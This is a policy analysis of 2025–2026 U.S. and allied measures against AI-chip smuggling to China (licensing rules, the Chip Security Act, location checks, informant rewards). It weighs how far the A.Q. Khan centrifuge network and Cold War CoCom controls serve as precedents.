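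In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair and claimed that 90 percent of it was made in China. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), reported more than 100 hours of continuous running and an output of more than 15 watts. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts. Langdao Silex expects to need three to five years to reach mass production, according to Li (2026) in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*.

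Power matters because a dim source has to shine on each part of the wafer for longer. With 15 watts instead of 300, exposing a wafer would take about 20 times as long, so a fab would need about 20 machines to do the work of one. 100 hours is only a little over four days, while a fab's lithography machines are meant to run day and night for months. The company has a more powerful design, but so far it has only demonstrated the principle.

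A light source is also only one part of a machine. Langdao Silex, whose founders came from a laboratory at Tsinghua University, has no known connection with the Shenzhen project. The company's investors include SMIC's investment arm, so SMIC seems to be funding more than one way of replacing ASML.

Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thought that announcements of EUV progress were partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-funded projects need to show results and attract more money. Both explanations fit a start-up at a trade fair, but they fit the Shenzhen machine less well because the government tried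 to keep it secret.

Ahn also said that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. The deliveries promised for 2026 may change that. Even then, the first machines would reach a fab several years after the announcement, and ASML had already been selling the technology for two decades. An EUV machine is much harder to build, and in August 2026 James reported that the Chinese prototype had still not made a chip.

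## How governments and chip firms police intermediaries, 2025 to 2026

SMIC and Huawei cannot yet make enough good AI chips, so intermediaries who can get foreign ones to Chinese companies still have plenty of customers. Until recently, a dealer in Malaysia could buy restricted servers without an American licence, and a data centre there could apparently rent them to a Chinese company without breaking any rule. The United States closed both gaps on paper in November 2026, and Congress is close to requiring chipmakers to check where their products are after a sale.

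| Measure | Weakness it addresses | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for five more countries | Buyers there who send chips on to China | Rule, in force since 19 November |
| Licences for data centres with large Chinese customers | Renting chips abroad | Part of the same rule |
| Customer checks by foundries | Designers who order dies for someone else | Rule of January 2025, tighter since November 2026 |
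| Chip Security Act | No check on a chip's location after its sale | Bill, cleared for the final defence bill |
| Rewards for informants | Insiders with no reason to speak up | Bill; Senate approval in May |
| Ten years to bring a case | Slow investigations | Bill; committee approval in April |
| Malaysian permits for American AI chips | No local law against sending them on | In force since July 2025 |
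| Nvidia's tracking software | Customers who hide where chips are | Company policy, announced 30 November |

### Licences for five more countries

BIS announced its new rule on 15 November 2026 and filed the text for publication the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it already binds exporters, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

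Anyone sending advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, now needs a licence. BIS explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the five "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Licensing officers will judge each application separately. They will also consider how well the country's own export controls work and how closely it cooperates with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*.

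Under the old rules, BIS might first hear of a Malaysian buyer after the servers had shipped. It can now look into the buyer before they ship, and prosecutors can use the signed application against anyone who lied in it. But a buyer who lies convincingly can still get a licence. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled a Commerce Department inspector who was on site with its servers, so an officer who saw only its paperwork would probably have believed it too.

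Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement, provided the exporter files reports on the sales. This spares American cloud companies a lot of delay when they build data centres in Southeast Asia. But Janford Realtor and Hao Global were also American companies, so BIS will need to read the reports carefully. The exemption does not cover the United Arab Emirates, where Khan's network repacked its goods. Chips going there need a licence unless the deal involves only preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

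Nvidia warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported. The five governments could object instead that they may be punished for failing to enforce another country's controls. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or even stricter licensing. Some developing countries resented Resolution 1540 for a similar reason, even though it came from the UN Security Council rather than a single country.

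The rule is about two weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of what it does to smuggling.

### Chips that stay abroad

The same rule covers chips that Chinese companies use outside China. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the price Greg Lui allegedly paid, that many would cost about $26 million, and Megaspeed's contracts were worth enough to buy around 500 times as many.

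Several linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work among them. An operator that later starts renting to a large Chinese customer needs a licence at that point, even if the chips arrived legally. Operators that already have such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or face future export restrictions. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

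The rule also makes suppliers ask about their customers' customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter should keep records of how the data centre checks its clients and their ownership. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the exporter has to resolve the matter before shipping. A supplier who prefers not to know is therefore in a much weaker position than Philips was when it sold to a Swiss postal address. Some data centres will dislike the duty, because their customers may not want a chip supplier to know who they are.

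Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over such services, which suggests it did not think it already had that power.

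BIS now says that renting chips to Chinese companies was illegal all along. Its October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS reads this as covering chips whose computing power goes to a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is somewhat mocking about the claim, since companies had built data centres across Southeast Asia on the understanding that such renting was legal. A court might well uphold the new licence requirement but refuse to punish anyone for renting chips in 2024.

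### Orders placed for someone else

In January 2025, three months after TSMC reported that its dies might have reached a restricted company, BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It requires foundries and chip-packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer has official approval or they can show otherwise.

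A foundry now needs a good reason to fill an order from an unfamiliar designer, whereas TSMC could fill an order from Sophgo unless something about it looked wrong. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for legitimate Israeli designers, because Israel is outside the groups of countries whose designers can qualify as "authorized". They will need individual approval instead.

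It is hard to tell whether the 2025 rule has worked. TechInsights found TSMC dies in Huawei processors nine months later, but Huawei could have taken them from stock it already had.

### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, but it is not law. Huizenga announced in *UNANIMOUS* that the committee vote was 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote. The bill still had to go to the full House, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* explained.

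Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version contained the act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last lawmaker involved to agree to include it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not published that text by 4 December. Both chambers still have to vote on it, and the president has to sign it.

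The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone somewhere it should not. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspect that it has, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*.

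The committee's text also allows periodic audits at the buyer's premises instead of a tracker, and a draft that the House Rules Committee published lists another alternative, certificates from American companies that keep control of their own chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise ones. She has no legal training, but the Super Micro case supports her objection, since the alleged preparations for the government's inspection took place the day before it.

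The official cost estimate is low but incomplete. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to need ten more employees and $12 million between 2026 and 2031. It expected companies' costs to stay below $214 million a year, but that figure covers only the information that companies without licences would have to supply. Because exporters already need a licence, the office did not count new licence conditions as a cost of the bill. The estimate therefore leaves out what chipmakers might spend on tracking, the cost they are most likely to complain about.

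The defence bill is also set to include two related acts. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Its provisions on renting chips abroad could also strengthen the legal basis for the November rule.

The Match Act targets the equipment in SMIC's fabs. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the administration would then impose controls on their companies. An earlier draft would have banned firms such as ASML from servicing some of their machines in China. The current draft would require them to get American permission first. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections to all three measures in July.

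### What a location check can show

The most discussed way to locate a chip is to time its replies to messages from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That rules out mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur.

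A slow response proves much less, because networks delay messages for many ordinary reasons. Using several servers in different places helps. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, the method can identify the country a chip is in, and developers have demonstrated it on H100s. That would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but less useful for telling Singapore from the Malaysian city just across the strait.

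The server also has to verify which chip answered. Advanced chips can already prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key, a feature called remote attestation. Attestation would have been useful in the Super Micro case, where brokers allegedly moved the serial-number stickers.

A location check cannot show who is using a chip or what for, so a server in Malaysia would pass even if it worked all day for a company in Beijing. A chip that doesn't respond might be in China, but it might also be broken, switched off or still in its box, and somebody has to go and look to find out.

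The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, Nvidia's own representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking where chips are. That makes it difficult to argue that tracking is impossible, but a demonstration with cooperative users is little evidence that tracking would be reliable with people who have something to hide.

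The objection on security and privacy is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with a built-in way for the government to listen in. A researcher found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone used it. A chip that answers a timing message gives away far less than the Clipper chip did, but any new software inside a data centre gives hackers another target, and foreign customers may not believe that it reports only a location.

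### Inspectors and informants

An end-use check is a visit to see whether a buyer has the goods and is using them as promised. All the other measures depend on these visits to some extent, since officials have to follow up on suspicious licences and chips that stop responding. The visits need skilled people, and BIS has few for its range of work. Its budget for every kind of good it controls was about $191 million in fiscal year 2024.

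The ten employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate would mainly write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention extra inspectors abroad. The $12 million for the ten employees would buy about 340 H100s at Lui's alleged price, a small fraction of what the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted.

The two allegedly staged visits in the Super Micro case suggest that more inspectors would not help much if they only counted boxes. Security camera footage from before the second visit became evidence, so the inspection may have been unintentionally useful.

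The US government may also get more time to bring cases over export violations. The limit is now generally five years, but on 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 for a bill that would extend it to ten, according to its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). BIS settled with Applied Materials nearly four years after the last shipment, and Swiss prosecutors had to drop some offences against the Tinners because the time limit had passed.

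Rewards for informants could speed up enforcement. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reported that people whose original information led to a penalty could receive 10 to 30 percent of the amount. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and keep the informant updated. For a penalty as large as the one Applied Materials paid, the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million.

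Frits Veerman lost his job after he tried to warn FDO about Khan. The bill would forbid employers to dismiss anyone for making a lawful report, but an American agency would probably struggle to protect a warehouse worker in Thailand. Because rewards would come out of fines, an informant who exposed a front company with few assets might get almost nothing, while one inside a large manufacturer could become rich. The scheme is untested for chips, but trying it would cost the public little.

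### Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

In 2004 the Malaysian police concluded that B.S.A. Tahir had broken no Malaysian law. Malaysian law left a similar gap for American AI chips until July 2025. Malaysia then began to require a permit to export them or move them through the country, with immediate effect, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. In the Lui case, a Malaysian official allegedly learned by email that 27 servers had gone to China. A similar shipment could now be an offence in Malaysia.

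In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister added that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and how much electricity they use, The Vanguard USA reported. The electricity figures could help regulators spot diverted chips, because AI servers use a great deal of power. If a data centre had imported thousands of servers but used little electricity, the servers might be somewhere else.

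The permit has been in force for more than a year, but the American cases provide little evidence of its effect, because much of the alleged trade through Malaysia took place in 2024 and the Super Micro servers reportedly went to a Thai company.

Singapore used its fraud law in February 2025 to charge three men over false statements to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. It can bring such cases without adopting the American controls, because lying to a supplier is already an offence there. Taiwan went further and put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025. The indictments in Keelung suggest that Taiwanese investigators are looking for diverted servers, although prosecutors say more than half of the 130 servers in that case had already reached China.

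### Nvidia's compliance posts and Huang's testimony

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He later said that Nvidia had repeatedly tested and sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

Huang was more careful under oath. On 1 December 2026 he answered questions from House committee leaders for nearly 12 hours behind closed doors. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) quotes a Democrat who was there as saying that Huang accepted that some American AI chips had reached China illegally, but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. He also said that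 he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to the public radio station WBJB.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness" and said Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video game company. The public has not seen the testimony Mast was describing, and his committee wrote one of the bills that Nvidia's troubles have helped advance. Dan Traficonte, who studies technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that a customer could have got away with it even if Nvidia had done everything in its power to prevent it.

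Nvidia has since created posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Having a chief compliance officer should at least settle who is responsible, which Huang and his top lawyer could not agree on. It is too early to know whether the new officers can stop a profitable sale. Super Micro also had compliance staff, and prosecutors say one of its board members helped deceive them.

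Fleet Intelligence may make more difference than the new posts, because it gives Nvidia information that does not depend on what customers say. But Nvidia requires it only of certain foreign cloud companies, and many servers reach users through manufacturers and resellers. If a chip running the software stopped reporting, Nvidia would know which customer to visit.

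## How far the centrifuge precedent applies to chips

With licences, end-use checks and rewards for informants, governments hope to do better against chip smugglers than they did against Khan. Whether they can depends partly on how similar the two trades are. Researchers have compared nuclear and chip controls since at least 2023 for different purposes, and the comparison suits some better than others.

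### Who compares chips with nuclear technology

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) predicted that chip smuggling would become larger and better organised, and offered as a "direct analogy" that Iran and North Korea had built their nuclear programmes by smuggling dual-use goods. At the time, CNAS guessed that independent traders were bringing hundreds of controlled chips into China a year, or perhaps the low thousands. It thought a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 for 2024. If that is right, the earlier range was too low. Whether smuggling has become better organised is harder to judge, because the American court cases mostly describe traders and company insiders and show no sign of a government purchasing office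 like Pakistan's.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They suggest accounting for chips in a similar way to how governments account for nuclear material, with serial numbers and inspections. They also see limits to the comparison. Chips give off no radiation, so detectors at a port cannot pick them up, and a capable AI model has many more uses than enriched uranium.

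*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines whether countries could check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI. It finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems had no known major failures, although an earlier one, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, checking large groups of AI chips would be no harder than problems states have already managed. But his inspectors would work in countries that had agreed to admit them, and China has not agreed to the American controls.

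*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. To restrain a rival superpower, it relies on the threat that each side would sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. It therefore gives less support to nuclear-style controls against China than the quotation suggests, although it also favours stopping a buyer in Singapore from sending chips to China.

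### The case that controls fail

Pessimists can find plenty of support in Khan's record. Nearly every country had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and an international agency had inspectors to check. Yet Albright and Hinderstein thought the most disturbing thing about the network was how poorly this system did at exposing and stopping it. *A Study of the A.Q. Khan Network*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a thesis by Christopher Clary that calls it "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever".

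Chip controls start from a weaker position than centrifuge controls did. No treaty restricts the chips, and no foreign inspector has a right to look for them in China. Smuggling also pays well. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported deals, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all export controls. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, a little over three years after the first chip controls.

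Controls may also encourage a buyer to make the goods at home. Iran did this with centrifuges, and Kemp thinks nearly any state could have built a basic one anyway. If China does the same with chips, smugglers could profit from the controls for some years, and Nvidia could then face a Chinese competitor that the controls helped create.

### The case that controls buy time

Optimists can reply that Khan's network had only three known customers for its centrifuges in 16 years. Iran needed 12 years to run its first centrifuge on uranium gas, and Libya never managed to. Governments also missed several chances to act sooner, starting with the warnings in the Netherlands. An article in The Dispatch (2021) calls the damage unprecedented and lasting, but says the scandal spurred governments to close gaps.

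On this view, a control succeeds if it delays the buyer long enough to matter. An analyst in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says the goal should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale". James Sanders of CNAS thinks the United States could go further and cut chip smuggling to negligible levels if it had the political will. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls may only delay the spread of a capability to other countries, and say society would have to use that time to prepare.

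Chips are much easier to track than centrifuge parts because each can be individually identified. In 2023 CNAS proposed a register of exported chips and random inspections. If 10,000 chips out of a million had gone missing, each random check would have a 1 percent chance of selecting one of them, and 229 checks would have a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one. BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks on all kinds of goods in 2021, so 229 is not an unreasonable number.

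Smuggling on today's scale should be even easier to find. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled chips represents about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. If 3 percent of the chips on a register were missing, 76 random checks would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The difficulty is preventing owners from faking the checks, for example with dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case. CNAS suggested requiring owners to mail a particular chip to an American office at short notice, which they couldn't do if the chip were already in China.

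Trade records may also help reveal chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 H100s at the price Greg Lui allegedly paid. Customs statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But an analyst found it using published figures, whereas investigators of the Khan network needed wiretaps and informants.

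### The case for a different precedent

Others think Khan is the wrong comparison and the Cold War a better one. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which kept lists of technology that members should not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications and machine tools. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the Texas National Security Review, uses CoCom's history to predict what will happen to the controls on China.

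The Soviet effort to acquire Western technology closely resembles the chip case. The Soviet Union was a rival superpower with plenty of good scientists, unlike Libya, and it wanted goods that Western companies sold every day. By the early 1980s, around 1,000 KGB officers were working to steal foreign technology. In the best-known case, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold milling machines that helped a Leningrad shipyard make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had earlier refused, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

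CoCom's lists also kept growing. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted to control personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Members asked for exceptions, which reached thousands a year in the 1970s. Similarly, the US has extended its chip controls to more equipment and countries while licensing H200s for Chinese companies.

CoCom may still have delayed Soviet progress. The head of the Pentagon's export control effort estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years. Both estimates come from officials with a stake in the controls, but they suggest that export controls could be worth having even when some technology gets through.

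*Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that controls on China will achieve less than those on the Soviet bloc did, mainly because Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones were at using the foreign technology they obtain. Soviet managers once made British exporters change the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise. Chinese firms took foreign solar technology and came to dominate the world market. America's allies also have more to lose now. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

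The study is less convincing when it suggests that scarcity may be making Chinese AI companies better. Its main example is DeepSeek, which surprised the industry in January 2025 with a model trained on relatively few chips. But DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips are a lasting chokepoint, because developers can now improve models with better algorithms and a country may gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model. Chatham House would add controls on who can use powerful models and rent computing power. These are good reasons not to rely on chips alone. But better algorithms also help laboratories with more chips, and Chatham House accepts that export controls on chips limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

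CoCom is the better guide to how allies and licensing officials are likely to behave. The court files on Khan's associates are more useful for understanding why a particular supplier failed to notice a false customer, because they describe this in detail.

### Where the trades differ

A government that wants a bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of enriched uranium, whatever its rivals have. AI companies compete with one another, so a company's position depends on how many chips it has compared with the others. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2, and thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030. Controls that let through a tenth of the centrifuges a state wants may only delay its bomb, but equally leaky controls on chips may keep a Chinese laboratory behind.

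That argument is weaker for specific dangers, such as a model that can help design a biological weapon. Such a model may require a minimum amount of computing, much as a bomb requires a minimum amount of uranium, except that the computing needed falls as algorithms improve. Sastry and colleagues expect such abilities to spread over time to developers with less computing power.

Centrifuge designs go out of date slowly. Nearly all of Iran's 19,000 machines in 2014 still followed a design that Khan had brought from the Netherlands almost four decades earlier. Chips also last quite well (CNAS estimated that about 5 percent of one common type fail each year in heavy use), but they lose their relative value quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity worldwide was doubling every nine months. At that rate, a shipment equal to 1 percent of a quarter's world sales would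 equal only a sixteenth of 1 percent of a quarter's sales three years later. Khan's customers needed the drawings only once, but a chip buyer who wants to keep up has to go on smuggling, and each new shipment gives investigators another chance to detect it.

The lawful market also differs greatly. Hardly anyone buys centrifuges, so an order for rotors stands out. Nvidia and its distributors sell millions of chips, including to China, where about one million arrived legally in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Smuggled servers are hard to spot among so many legal ones. But Khan had more suppliers to choose from. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of six to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while some steps in making an AI chip depend on a single company. Having so few manufacturers favours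 controls on them, but the volume of legal sales makes chips much harder to follow once they leave the factory.

China has a chip industry, whereas Khan's customers had almost no centrifuge industry when they came to him. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the output of Chinese chip designers so far at about 904,000 H100 equivalents, most of it from Huawei. But TSMC may have made much of this total in Taiwan. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 two-die 910Cs, which would need about 1.9 million dies. TSMC reportedly made two to three million dies for the Sophgo order, and SMIC also made some of Huawei's dies.

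Forecasts of what China can produce by itself vary widely. David Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could print tens of millions of Ascend dies a year. The second figure assumes that SMIC makes nothing else on its most advanced lines, and each die still needs memory and packaging before it can be used, so the two figures conflict less than they appear to. Chinese developers seem to prefer foreign hardware for now. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training.

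AI chips also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan never joined that treaty, but most of Khan's later customers did, so inspectors had a right to ask questions in Iran and Libya. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI points out, so a dealer there can advertise them online. Belfield proposes an agreement under which countries could import advanced chips only if they accepted rules on AI and inspections to check compliance. It might attract countries that depend on imports, but China would have less reason to join as its own chips improve.

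Finally, Khan's drawings were valuable because a determined country could set up workshops to build centrifuges from them, whereas Huawei had chip designs but still needed TSMC to make the dies. A trained AI model is easy to copy, and anyone who gets hold of its files can run it with far less computing power than the training took. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel, since nobody can copy enriched uranium.

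### A thousand centrifuges and a thousand chips

A thousand P-2 centrifuges, a tenth of Libya's order, could make enough weapons-grade uranium for about one bomb a year, which would change a great deal for a country that had none.

A thousand H100s would fill about 125 servers and cost around $35 million at the price Lui allegedly paid. At the rate alleged in the Super Micro indictment, the defendants would have diverted that many in less than two days. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If the owner gets 40 percent of that in practice, 1,000 of them could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations in a year. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵. The thousand chips would need about 19 months to repeat it and roughly 16,000 years to complete the largest training run he considers possible by 2030.

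Better algorithms would shorten both times, but a thousand extra chips would still make little difference to China, which can use nearly 3,000 times as many. The same thousand chips could make a real difference to a terrorist group that had obtained a dangerous model and only wanted to run it. The centrifuge comparison therefore fits China less well than it fits the small buyers that worry Hendrycks and colleagues.

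### Smuggled chips as a share of China's total

ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). It converts other chips to H100 equivalents by peak speed, which undervalues some of them. The H20, for example, is slow by this measure but very good at running trained models.

About 1.03 million of the 2.8 million chips are abroad, where Chinese companies rent them. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips that entered China, so the smuggled share depends on whether the total includes the rented chips. The table uses Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's central figures for the rest: 460,000 legal imports, 904,000 Chinese chips and the 1.03 million rented chips.

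| Smuggled by the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Share of computing power inside China | Share with rented chips included |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 18% | 11% |
| 660,000 (median) | 33% | 22% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 54% | 40% |

The true uncertainty is wider than the table shows, because the other figures could be wrong too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* also gives about 2.8 million, using a second method based on how much computing Chinese AI services seem to need. ChinaTalk found the agreement encouraging, but it may be partly luck, because the second method assumes that about 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment, and changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000.

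Smugglers may have supplied a third of the computing power inside China, which is a serious failure of enforcement. Yet ChinaTalk's total for China, even with smuggled and rented chips, is only about an eighth to a seventh of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out smuggled chips and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. The controls are probably part of the reason China's share is so small, but nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them.

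By ChinaTalk's count, renting gave China more computing power than smuggling, legal imports or its own industry. Khan's customers had no equivalent to renting. A country can pay a foreign company to enrich its uranium, but the uranium has to be transported back, and inspectors can weigh it.

### What carries over for each kind of leak

The centrifuge precedent applies in part to finished chips. Chip smugglers hide the buyer in much the same ways as Khan's partners did, so governments can reasonably copy the measures that worked against his network. But engineers could learn to build more centrifuges from a few samples, whereas smuggled chips don't teach the buyer to make more, so inspectors who find a small leak have less reason for alarm.

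The lesson about components applies well to chips. If the reports about Sophgo are right, TSMC was in much the same position as the Malaysian factory that made Khan's casings, since both filled an ordinary-looking order for a customer who was hiding the real buyer. The problem is easier with chips in one respect, because very few foundries can make an advanced die.

The centrifuge precedent also holds for production equipment. Khan's traders and Applied Materials both looked for leeway in export rules to do the business they wanted. Governments have more leverage after the sale of a chip-making machine than after the sale of a lathe, but that leverage will weaken as Chinese suppliers improve.

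The centrifuge precedent mostly doesn't apply to written designs, because so few countries have a fab that could use a stolen chip layout. It does apply when a process recipe reaches a company with its own fab, as Samsung's allegedly reached CXMT.

The lesson about tacit knowledge holds for chips and may matter more than it did for centrifuges. Libya had few engineers for Khan's associates to teach, while China has thousands who can learn from the ASML veterans and other experts it recruits, and much of that recruitment is legal.
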